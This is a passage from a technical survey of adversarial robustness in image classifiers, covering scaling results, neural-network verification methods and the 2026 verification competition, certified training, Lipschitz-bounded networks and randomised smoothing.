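| Large | 1.28 million images | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | 1.28 million images | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Huge | 13 million images | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion images | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Switching from the large network to the huge one gained only 0.2 points on the smallest dataset, although it more than tripled the computation. The huge network improved substantially with more images. The CIFAR-10 formula implies the same pattern, because enlarging the network reduces only one of the formula's terms.

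The largest network reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous best that Wang and colleagues cite and about nine points above the best ImageNet network in Bunzel's compilation. It was also more robust to changes measured in norms not used in its training. Its accuracy under an ℓ1 attack was 46.7%, compared with 33.8% for the best earlier network.

Wang and colleagues saw no saturation point, but this does not contradict a ceiling near 90%, since their networks were still far below it. They also did not fit a curve to estimate where the gains would end. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later reported 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet, using synthetic images. It also reported that the training loss could start to oscillate and lead to overfitting, so a disappointing result at this scale may come from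 unstable training rather than a fundamental limit.

Studies that use weaker tests can make scaling look more effective. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights in a network. But its tests consisted of random perturbations, geometric masks, added objects, image corruptions and changes of style. None of these searches for the worst permitted change, so the trend is weak evidence about worst-case robustness.

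### Other evidence on the ceiling

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) had earlier also found, in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, that computation alone adds little robustness. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted a power law to the best results, with an exponent of 0.01. At that rate, ten times the computation would raise robust accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%. Because they used at most a million synthetic images, most of the extra computation went into larger networks, longer training and stronger training attacks. The exponent would probably have been larger with more data. Their power law has no plateau, but it cannot continue indefinitely because it would eventually predict an accuracy above 100%.

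The synthetic images may also inflate the CIFAR-10 results. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) reports that robustness improves most on test images that closely resemble synthetic training images. In some experiments, training on only the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test images gave about the same robustness as training on all of them. If this also applies to the networks behind the formula, their robust accuracy on genuinely new photographs would be lower, and the plateau might be too.

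Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a different explanation for the remaining failures. They studied 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including the 73.71% record holder, and estimated how much variety there is among the images that each network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. Their main measure is the number of independent directions in which these images vary substantially. It was about 10 for real photographs of one class, about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network, and about 250 for the most robust networks. Most of the images that even these networks confidently labelled "cat" or "truck" looked like noise to people.

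The measure fell as robust accuracy rose, which fits the researchers' hypothesis that networks are easy to fool because they accept far too many images as members of each class. But the researchers generated the images by altering random noise until the network became confident. An easily fooled network needs only a slight alteration, which leaves nearly all the noise in place and gives a high count. The correlation may therefore arise partly because the count and robust accuracy both reflect how easily a network is fooled.

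Their results suggest that today's most robust networks differ from human vision in ways that invalid test images cannot explain. They do not show whether the difference would persist at 10³⁰ operations. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the scaling experiments with another architecture to see whether the plateau moves.

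## Proving the robustness of a trained network

Attacks give only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. Verifiers give a lower bound by trying to prove for each test image that no permitted change can alter the correct prediction. They work on networks whose weights are fixed.

Let s_y be the network's score for the correct class of an image x, and s_j its score for some other class j. For every wrong class, the verifier needs the smallest lead that the correct class can have within the budget:

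m_j = min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ s_y(x + δ) − s_j(x + δ) ].

If all these minimum leads are positive, the network classifies every permitted version of the image correctly. If one is negative, the δ that produces it is an adversarial example. Proving robustness requires a lower bound on the true minimum, but an attack can only find values at or above it.

Complete verifiers find the exact minimum, or at least its sign, and always reach an answer given enough time. Incomplete verifiers save time by computing only a lower bound on m_j (*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, 2026). A positive bound is a valid proof, but a negative one is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, note that incomplete verifiers usually fail more often as the network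 gets deeper or ε gets larger.

### Interval bounds

Most networks in this research use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise. The simplest proof method computes the lowest and highest values each neuron can take, one layer at a time.

Take a network with two inputs, both between 0.4 and 0.6:

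h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂

Here y is the lead of the correct class, and the proof must show that y is above 0. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2. If both were 0.2, y would be −0.1, so interval bounds give only y ≥ −0.1 and the proof fails.

h₁ and h₂ can never both be positive, because h₁ is positive only when x₁ > x₂ and h₂ only when x₂ > x₁. Interval bounds don't account for this, but splitting the problem into cases by the sign of x₁ − x₂ does. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 0.2, so y ≥ 0.1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 0.2, so again y ≥ 0.1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the property.

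Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, call a neuron unstable if the interval for z includes both negative and positive values. A stable neuron always outputs zero or always passes z on, so it behaves like a linear function and needs no split. Each split on an unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so 20 unstable neurons can produce up to about a million cases.

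### Linear relaxation

A cheaper way to keep track of the connection is to enclose each unstable neuron between two straight lines. If z lies between l and u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.1. This gives

h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1

h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1.

Adding the two lines cancels the terms in x₁ and x₂, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.2 and y ≥ 0.1. Linear relaxation therefore proves this property without a split. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, starts at the output and substitutes such lines layer by layer until the bound depends only on the inputs. The bound's smallest value over the permitted changes is then as easy to compute as the worst attack on a linear classifier.

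The lines are not always tight enough. Suppose the second neuron is h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the output is y = 0.25 − h₁ − h₂. Interval bounds give y ≥ −0.15 and the lines give y ≥ −0.05, but the true minimum is 0.05. The lines are loosest at z = 0, where the neuron outputs 0 but the upper line allows 0.1.

### Exact encodings

Complete verifiers must represent the bend in each ReLU exactly. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats verification as a search for neuron values that satisfy the network's equations and produce a wrong output. It adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by allowing some neurons to violate their ReLU equations at first and then repairing them one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing. If no case has a solution, no adversarial example exists.

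Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable neuron a switch a that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. General-purpose optimisation software can then search for the smallest lead. Tighter bounds l and u leave fewer neurons that need a switch. According to Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. In practice, solvers can rule out many combinations of switch settings at once. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, reports that commercial software solves many instances in a reasonable time.

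### Branch-and-bound in α,β-CROWN

Branch-and-bound combines splitting with bounds that are quick to compute. The verifier first tries to prove the property for the whole region. If that fails, it splits one unstable neuron, computes new bounds for the two resulting cases, and splits again only the cases it has not yet proved.

In the second example the lines fail at first, so the verifier might split on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 0.2, so y ≥ 0.05, which proves that half. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the lines still give only y ≥ −0.05, but splitting again on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1 gives y ≥ 0.05 in both parts. The proof takes three cases instead of four, and the saving can be much larger in a network with hundreds of unstable neurons.

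α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, took first place in the latest verification competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The α in its name refers to the slopes of the lower lines. Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so the verifier adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to get the highest lower bound. The β refers to weights on the split conditions. In the half where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, for example, subtracting β(x₁ − x₂) from the bound for any β ≥ 0 can only lower it, so the result is still valid. The verifier can then minimise over the original, simpler region, and the right β penalises points outside the half it is working on. A graphics processor computes the bounds for many branches at once. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming.

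### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

According to Brau and colleagues, Katz and colleagues also proved that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If they are right, no complete verifier can be fast on every ReLU network.

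Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete. A proposed example can be checked quickly, but a proof that none exists may have to be very long.

The theorem concerns the hardest networks and properties, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. One part of the competition uses networks that encode random logical formulas. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable, and a counterexample exists only if some assignment makes the formula true. The formulas have up to 100 variables, which allows about 10³⁰ assignments, but α,β-CROWN and three other verifiers solved all 100 instances.

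Small image classifiers can also be easy to verify. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, given 45 seconds of branch-and-bound per query, timed out on 1% of queries for handwritten digits, 1% for CIFAR-10, 1.6% for German traffic signs and 5% for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. NP-completeness does not limit how robust a network can be, or rule out networks whose design allows a proof with little computation.

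### Results of the 2026 verification competition

The competition's main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran all the verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. The rules capped the total time for most benchmarks at six hours, so the limit for a single instance was usually between 20 seconds and a few minutes.

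α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties (59%), refuted 1,182 (35%) and left 209 (6%) without a correct answer. In one of the 209 it gave an answer that the organisers judged incorrect or unsupported. The total flatters the verifier somewhat, because almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, all of which it solved. Without them, the unresolved share is 9%.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Time per instance | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
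|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | up to 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
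| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Network size is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network, but some of these let the attacker change only one pixel. The vision transformers have about two thousand times fewer weights than VGG-16, but more than a third of their instances remained unresolved at ε = 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. No verifier proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which round most of their internal values to +1 or −1, although the best of these networks correctly classifies 96% of unaltered German signs.

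The shares in the table are not certified robust accuracies, because the organisers and their contributors selected the instances. For the vision transformers, they removed images on which an attack succeeded and images that a simple proof method could verify, leaving the difficult ones. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images that were easy to verify but kept some that have adversarial examples.

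A better indication of performance on a whole test set comes from six networks that Ladner and colleagues describe, all trained in a way that makes proofs easier. α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. For three of the CIFAR-10 networks the results were:

| Network and budget (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
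| Wide, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |

The robust accuracy of the wide network lies between 60.28% and 74.61%, and that of the narrower network at 2/255 between 66.04% and 72.62%, assuming that each network correctly classifies the unaltered version of every image that timed out. The narrower network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one could still be more robust. The wide network's 1,433 timeouts alone took more than 16 days of computing time.

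Verifiers also contain bugs. In the main track, one verifier returned 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and another returned 58. The organisers can expose a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT came tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. It may have an unusually good method for transformers, or many of its proofs may be invalid, and the organisers had no way to tell which. Another entrant, SobolBox, earned full marks for 59 claimed proofs based on sampling, a method its own developer describes as unsound.

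Vibecheck, the verifier that placed second, solved 3,108 instances without a detected error. Two researchers, one of them a competition organiser, created it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check, so that who or what wrote the verifier would matter much less. Even a checked proof may assume exact arithmetic, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that rounding on real machines can invalidate such a proof.

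### Verifying many inputs together

To compute a network's certified robust accuracy, a developer has to verify the network on thousands of images, and most verifiers start from scratch on each one. BaVerLy, a complete verifier by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, handles several images at once.

BaVerLy computes separate bounds for each image up to an intermediate layer, merges them there, and tries to prove the rest for the whole batch. It merges at that layer because images of the same class produce more similar values deeper in the network. At the input, even similar images are too far apart to combine. Among the MNIST test images of handwritten digits, the closest pair differs by 0.33 in ℓ∞, much more than a typical ε. If the proof fails, the solver identifies one suspicious image. BaVerLy analyzes that image alone and continues with the others, reusing what it has already computed.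 It also uses earlier batches to choose the size of the next one.

On small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, this method was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying one image at a time. In the best case it was 4.1 times as fast, reducing the verification time from 24 hours to six. That is useful for a fixed test set, but if every additional unstable neuron doubled the work, a fourfold speedup would allow only two more unstable neurons in the same time.

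Other researchers store part of a finished proof as a template. If all the values that a new query can produce at some layer lie inside a region already proved safe, the verifier can stop there. Das and colleagues found that the benefit varies widely between networks. A template must allow for every neuron that is unstable in any of the queries it covers. If different queries make different neurons unstable, a template broad enough to cover them all is usually too loose to prove anything. Their tool predicts when templates will help and skips them otherwise, but on average it was only 1.13 times as fast as the existing template method.

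### How robustness varies between inputs

A verifier can also search for the largest ε at which an image is still provably safe, which Bosman and colleagues call the critical ε. It is the proved counterpart of the adversarial distance that Siedel and colleagues tried to estimate. Bosman and colleagues' program tests several values of ε at once, discards those that the first results make irrelevant, and narrows the range. Timeouts leave a gap between the largest ε proved safe and the smallest one found unsafe.

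For 11 of 12 small MNIST networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. Under such a distribution, most images have fairly similar critical values and a few can withstand much larger changes. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images. Images that withstood larger changes on one network also tended to do so on the others, although the correlation was weaker on test images and had clear exceptions.

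A safety argument should not use such a curve to estimate how many images would fail at a very small ε, where a test set contains few or no failures. That estimate would depend on the extreme lower tail, but a statistical test that fails to reject the log-normal shape mostly reflects the bulk of the images. The shape also did not hold for most of the adversarially trained networks. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, complete verification required too much computation to produce dependable distributions.

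### Why many images stay undecided

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation budget of 8/255, attacks succeed on nearly every image, so few images are left to prove robust. At smaller budgets, a larger share of images is undecided because attacks begin to fail but proofs do not yet succeed.

The proofs fail because errors in the bounds build up from layer to layer. Suppose a change to the image can move each of 100 neurons in the first layer by 0.96. Each neuron needs a different pattern of pixel changes to move that far, and no single image can contain all 100 patterns. Interval bounds are calculated as if all the neurons moved fully at once, and the same error recurs in the next layer with wider intervals. Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds, but every unstable neuron still adds some slack. A neuron whose z ranges from −0.2 to 0.2 can add as much as 0.1 times its outgoing weight.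 A thousand such neurons with weights of 0.01 could lower the bound on the lead by as much as 1, so the proof could fail even when the true lead is comfortably positive.

Branch-and-bound can remove the slack only by splitting unstable neurons, and neither ordinary nor adversarial training does anything to keep their number small. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the altered images that PGD finds, whereas a proof needs tight bounds over the whole permitted region. Bosman and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were generally more robust but took more computation to verify. Part of the reason is that a verifier can stop as soon as it finds one adversarial example, but has to cover every permitted change when there is none.

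An undecided image is therefore not necessarily fragile. Brau and colleagues point out that a network can be very hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it. Sidibomma (2026) also notes in *Cascading Robustness Verification* that networks trained with one robustness method can do poorly under a verifier that does not match that method. Another competition benchmark uses a program called ReluSplitter to rewrite a network so that it computes exactly the same function with more unstable neurons. The rewritten network is harder to verify, although it is exactly as robust as the original.

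The 2024 record holder on RobustBench poses most of these difficulties. It has 366 million weights, was trained only to resist attacks, and has a perturbation budget eight times that of the vision transformers in the competition. If a verifier could not prove robustness for any of the test images that withstand AutoAttack, those images would all remain undecided, and the proven lower bound on the network's robust accuracy would be zero.

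## Networks built or trained to carry a guarantee

A verifier has to work with the weights that training produced, and it usually fails on large networks trained only to resist attacks. Developers can avoid this by planning for the proof in advance. Certified training keeps an ordinary architecture but adjusts the weights so that a verifier's bounds stay tight. A Lipschitz-bounded network has an architecture that limits how quickly its scores can change, whatever weights it learns. Randomised smoothing can start from almost any classifier and takes a vote among its predictions on many noisy copies of each image. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), Lipschitz-bounded networks and smoothing currently give the best results in the ℓ2 norm. Most work on certified training concerns the ℓ∞ norm.

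### Training against interval bounds

Adversarial training reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training reduces an upper bound calculated from bounds on the network's scores. If the score bounds show that the correct class always scores higher than every wrong class, they also prove that the network is robust at that training image.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) puts interval bounds at the core of all recent leading methods. For each layer, the program tracks the centre c of every interval and its half-width r:

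c′ = Wc + b

r′ = |W|r

Here W contains the layer's weights, |W| their absolute values, and b the constants the layer adds. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5 and −0.3 and inputs of 0.6 ± 0.03 and 0.4 ± 0.03. Its weighted sum is 0.18 ± 0.024, which is always positive, so the neuron is stable. The bounds need only one extra multiplication per layer, so it is practical to recompute them throughout training.

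Interval bounds are far too loose for ordinary networks, but here gradient descent searches for weights that both classify well and keep the intervals narrow. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) benchmarked these methods in *CTBENCH* and found that the resulting networks have sparser activations, meaning more of their neurons output zero.

Tighter bounds often make training worse, which researchers call the paradox of certified training. One proposed explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and therefore harder to minimize with gradient descent.

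Training at the full budget from the start is unstable, so developers begin with ε = 0 and raise it gradually. Many newer methods also mix in attacks. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses

α × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss found by an attack),

where a higher α favours provable robustness. Another, SABR, finds a damaging image with PGD and computes interval bounds for a small box around it. The box does not cover every permitted change, so SABR's training loss proves nothing. The developer gets valid certificates afterwards by running a complete verifier over the full budget.

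Certified training greatly reduces clean accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe two standard-width CIFAR-10 networks, one for ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255 and one for 8/255. The 8/255 network's clean accuracy is 26 points lower than the other's. Its certified accuracy is 35.49%, only about three points higher than that of the network Zhang and colleagues trained in 2019.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) suggest in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that better tuning explains part of the progress since then. They automatically searched 300 configurations of each method on each benchmark. At 2/255, SABR improved on the best earlier results by more than a point in both clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, the oldest methods did about as well as the newest once both were properly tuned, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large budgets has stalled.

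Kaulen and colleagues also found that published figures are too high, because researchers commonly choose their training settings by looking at results on the test set. When they chose settings on separate images, every method did worse on the test set. The certified share would therefore probably be lower on new images, although the proofs for individual test images remain valid.

The final proofs also take a lot of computing time. Verifying the selected SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours without changing which networks performed best. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, says that until very recently these methods worked only for a narrow range of architectures.

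### Why certified training can lower robust accuracy

A network with more provable robustness can still be easier to attack. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) compared adversarial training with several kinds of certified training on the same images and perturbation budgets. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues attacked all the networks with an extended version of AutoAttack. The table shows how far the best certified method fell short of adversarial training.

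| Images | Budgets | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy under attack lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 in ℓ∞, 0.75 in ℓ2 | up to 2 points | 6 points in ℓ2, none in ℓ∞ |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 in ℓ∞, 36/255 in ℓ2 | up to 25 points | up to 15 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 in ℓ∞, 5/255 in ℓ2 | up to 35 points | up to 20 points |

On MNIST in ℓ∞, certified training gave the more robust network. The other gaps may be somewhat overstated, because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and that bound is probably looser for adversarially trained networks.

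De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute the loss to combinations of neuron values that interval bounds and linear relaxations allow for but no permitted image can produce. If some of these combinations would belong to another class, training still pushes the network to assign them to the original class. This resembles training on wrongly labelled images and leads to a cruder boundary between classes than the task requires.

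In the experiments, the gap grew when the perturbation budget was larger, when the permitted changes pointed more directly towards the nearest class boundary, and when the classes were closer together. The researchers could not move the classes in real photographs, so they tested the effect of distance on artificial data made up of points on two spheres, one inside the other, with one class on each.

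All three conditions also increased the number of unstable neurons, where the bounds are loosest. De Bartolomeis and colleagues therefore propose that unstable neurons link the conditions to the gap. The evidence is correlational, since nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while keeping everything else fixed.

The comparison covered older methods, not SABR or MTL-IBP. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, later showed that a recent certified training method can prevent catastrophic overfitting and, in some settings, match multi-step adversarial training under attack. But they tuned it for that purpose, so the result does not show that one network can have both the best provable and the best empirical robustness.

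### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L of a network bounds how much its output can change per unit change in its input. If F(x) is the list of class scores for an image x, then for every change δ

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂.

Let the margin be the lead of the highest score over the second-highest. An attacker closes it fastest by lowering the first score and raising the second equally. If the list of scores moves by a length t, each of the two can move by t/√2, so the margin shrinks by at most √2 × t. Since t is at most L‖δ‖₂, the predicted class cannot change as long as

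‖δ‖₂ < margin / (L√2).

With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.5/1.414 ≈ 0.354. The network already computes the scores, so each certificate takes only one more subtraction and one division. The guarantee is deterministic and holds against every ℓ2 attack within that radius. For ℓ∞, a similar argument gives a radius of margin/(2L), with L measured in that norm.

The formula gives a useful radius only if the upper bound on L is tight. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid bound, but it grows quickly with depth. In a network with 20 layers that can each double a distance, the product is about a million, and a margin of 0.5 certifies a radius of only 0.0000003. Dividing all the scores by a million would bring L down to about 1, but it would shrink the margin by the same factor and leave the radius unchanged.

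Developers therefore build every layer so that it cannot increase distances, which keeps L at or below 1 however many layers they stack. The usual building block is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its inputs and preserves the distances between them. Shrinking those distances would waste margin. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep weights orthogonal during training. A penalty can push the weights towards orthogonality, but it gives no exact guarantee. A formula can convert unrestricted parameters into orthogonal weights. The optimiser can also be restricted to moving between orthogonal matrices.

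The restriction rules out some successful designs, including standard transformers. Their central operation, attention, multiplies the input by itself, so no finite L holds for all inputs. Researchers have built modified versions with a finite L, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Even with L = 1, the network has to learn large margins. Ordinary training does little to widen the margin once the answer is right, so developers use losses that penalise margins below the one needed for the target radius. A large margin does not by itself make a network robust. Brau and colleagues show one CIFAR-10 image on which a standard network has a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 reduces that margin to zero. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

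### LipNeXt

Until recently, Lipschitz-bounded networks were small and gained little from added size. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to two billion weights. Their optimiser moves from one orthogonal matrix to another, approximating each step to reduce computation. To combine information from different parts of an image, LipNeXt shifts some of its internal values by one position, because shifting preserves distances and needs no weights. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a single channel and images that wrap around at the edges, the only convolutions that preserve distances exactly are shifts, with or without a change of sign.

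On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt network with 512 million weights, trained with extra synthetic images, has 92.7% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Its clean accuracy is only two points below that of RobustBench's standard network, so a network can now have a guarantee at very small radii without losing much clean accuracy.

Enlarging a network improves accuracy less at larger radii. Doubling the size from 256 million to 512 million weights raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points, but certified accuracy at 108/255 by only 0.9 points. Without synthetic images, increasing the size from 64 million to 256 million weights lowered certified accuracy at that radius from 45.9% to 43.3%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. More data may also have diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in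 which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy.

ImageNet remains much harder. The two-billion-weight network has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. For a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network that reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. The previous best certified accuracy in their comparison was 14.2%. Because this network misclassifies most unaltered photographs, even a perfect proof method could not raise its certified accuracy above 41%.

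The certificates also depend on L being 1. Many programs estimate a layer's constant with a method that approaches the true value from below. If the method stops early at 0.9 when the true value is 1, every certified radius is 11% too large. Brau and colleagues describe a model that a flawed program certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

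LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic and approximates its orthogonal updates, correcting the accumulated errors after each pass through the data. If each of 32 layers still stretched distances by 0.1%, the network's Lipschitz constant L would be about 1.03 and the reported radii about 3% too large. This error would matter little for most images, but a safety case that presents the guarantee as absolute should include a check of the final weights.

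### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and predicts the class that gets the most votes. Each copy is made by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Perturbing the image in a few particular directions can fool the original network, but it has less effect on a vote over thousands of noisy copies.

Let p be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class. The certified ℓ2 radius is

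R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1. If p is 0.6, R falls to 0.13, and at 0.5 or below there is no certificate.

The formula comes from the worst case for a given p, in which a flat boundary separates the noisy copies that receive the winning class from all the others. If a share p of the copies falls on the winning side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the image. Moving the image that far puts it on the boundary, where the vote splits evenly. Under any other arrangement with the same p, the image can move at least that far before the vote splits evenly.

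Brau and colleagues point out that this is another form of Lipschitz guarantee. The noise ensures that the function Φ⁻¹(probability of a class) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever network the developer started with, whereas LipNeXt gets its bound from its architecture.

A classifier that has never seen noisy images often misclassifies them, which makes p low. Developers can train it on noisy images or remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports ImageNet experiments that used an image generator to remove the noise, then an existing classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary images. More denoising steps lowered clean accuracy because each step added its own randomness.

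Training can make a large difference. On MNIST with σ = 0.25, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists the following approximate certified accuracies:

| Training method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic smoothing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.6% | 69.0% | 0.0% |
| Consistency training | 99.4% | 98.9% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.0% |

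Both methods drop to zero at a radius of 1 because no finite number of votes can prove that p is exactly 1. A larger σ raises this limit but makes the noisy images harder to recognise. Smoothing can also reduce accuracy much more for some classes than for others, according to work that De Bartolomeis and colleagues cite.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Hu and colleagues say that certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations, and note that most studies therefore test at most 1,000 images. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, certifying the full CIFAR-10 test set would take a billion evaluations. With the same number of copies per frame, a camera system that handles 30 frames a second would need three million evaluations every second to certify every frame.

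### The error probability of a smoothing certificate

The program estimates p from a sample, so it can be too optimistic. Its operator chooses an error probability α, the largest acceptable chance that the lower bound exceeds the true value. If all n noisy copies receive the same class, the bound follows directly. A class with true probability q wins every vote with probability qⁿ, and setting qⁿ = α gives

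p = α^(1/n).

For σ = 0.5 and 100,000 unanimous copies:

| Error probability α | Lower bound p | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.99993 | about 1.9 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.99979 | about 1.8 |

Making the error a million times less likely reduces the radius by only about 7%. To keep the original radius, the operator would need three times as many copies, because the number of copies, n, grows with the logarithm of 1/α. The radius shrinks even less when the vote is less one-sided. If 99% of the copies agree, R falls from about 1.14 to 1.13.

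Hu and colleagues argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes significantly more samples. Their objection to a probabilistic guarantee is fair where a rule requires a strict proof. It matters less in practice, because reaching an error probability of 10⁻⁹ takes only three times as many samples.

The inputs that receive no certificate matter much more than the chance that an issued certificate is wrong. In the MNIST example, basic smoothing leaves 31% of images without a correct certified prediction at a radius of 0.75, while the error probability is at most 0.1% at common settings. Lowering α to 10⁻⁹ would make the issued certificates more reliable, but slightly more images would go without one.

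An α of 10⁻⁹ is a probability per certificate, calculated over the random noise, so it is also a different quantity from the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. It does not include the chance that the certified class is wrong or that an attacker exceeds the radius. The guarantee describes an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, so the system must sample again to classify an altered image and can make a new sampling error.

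### Comparing certified radii

The table lists some of the strongest deterministic results. The three CIFAR-10 rows for LipNeXt describe the same network.

| Images | Network | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Certified training, small budget | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
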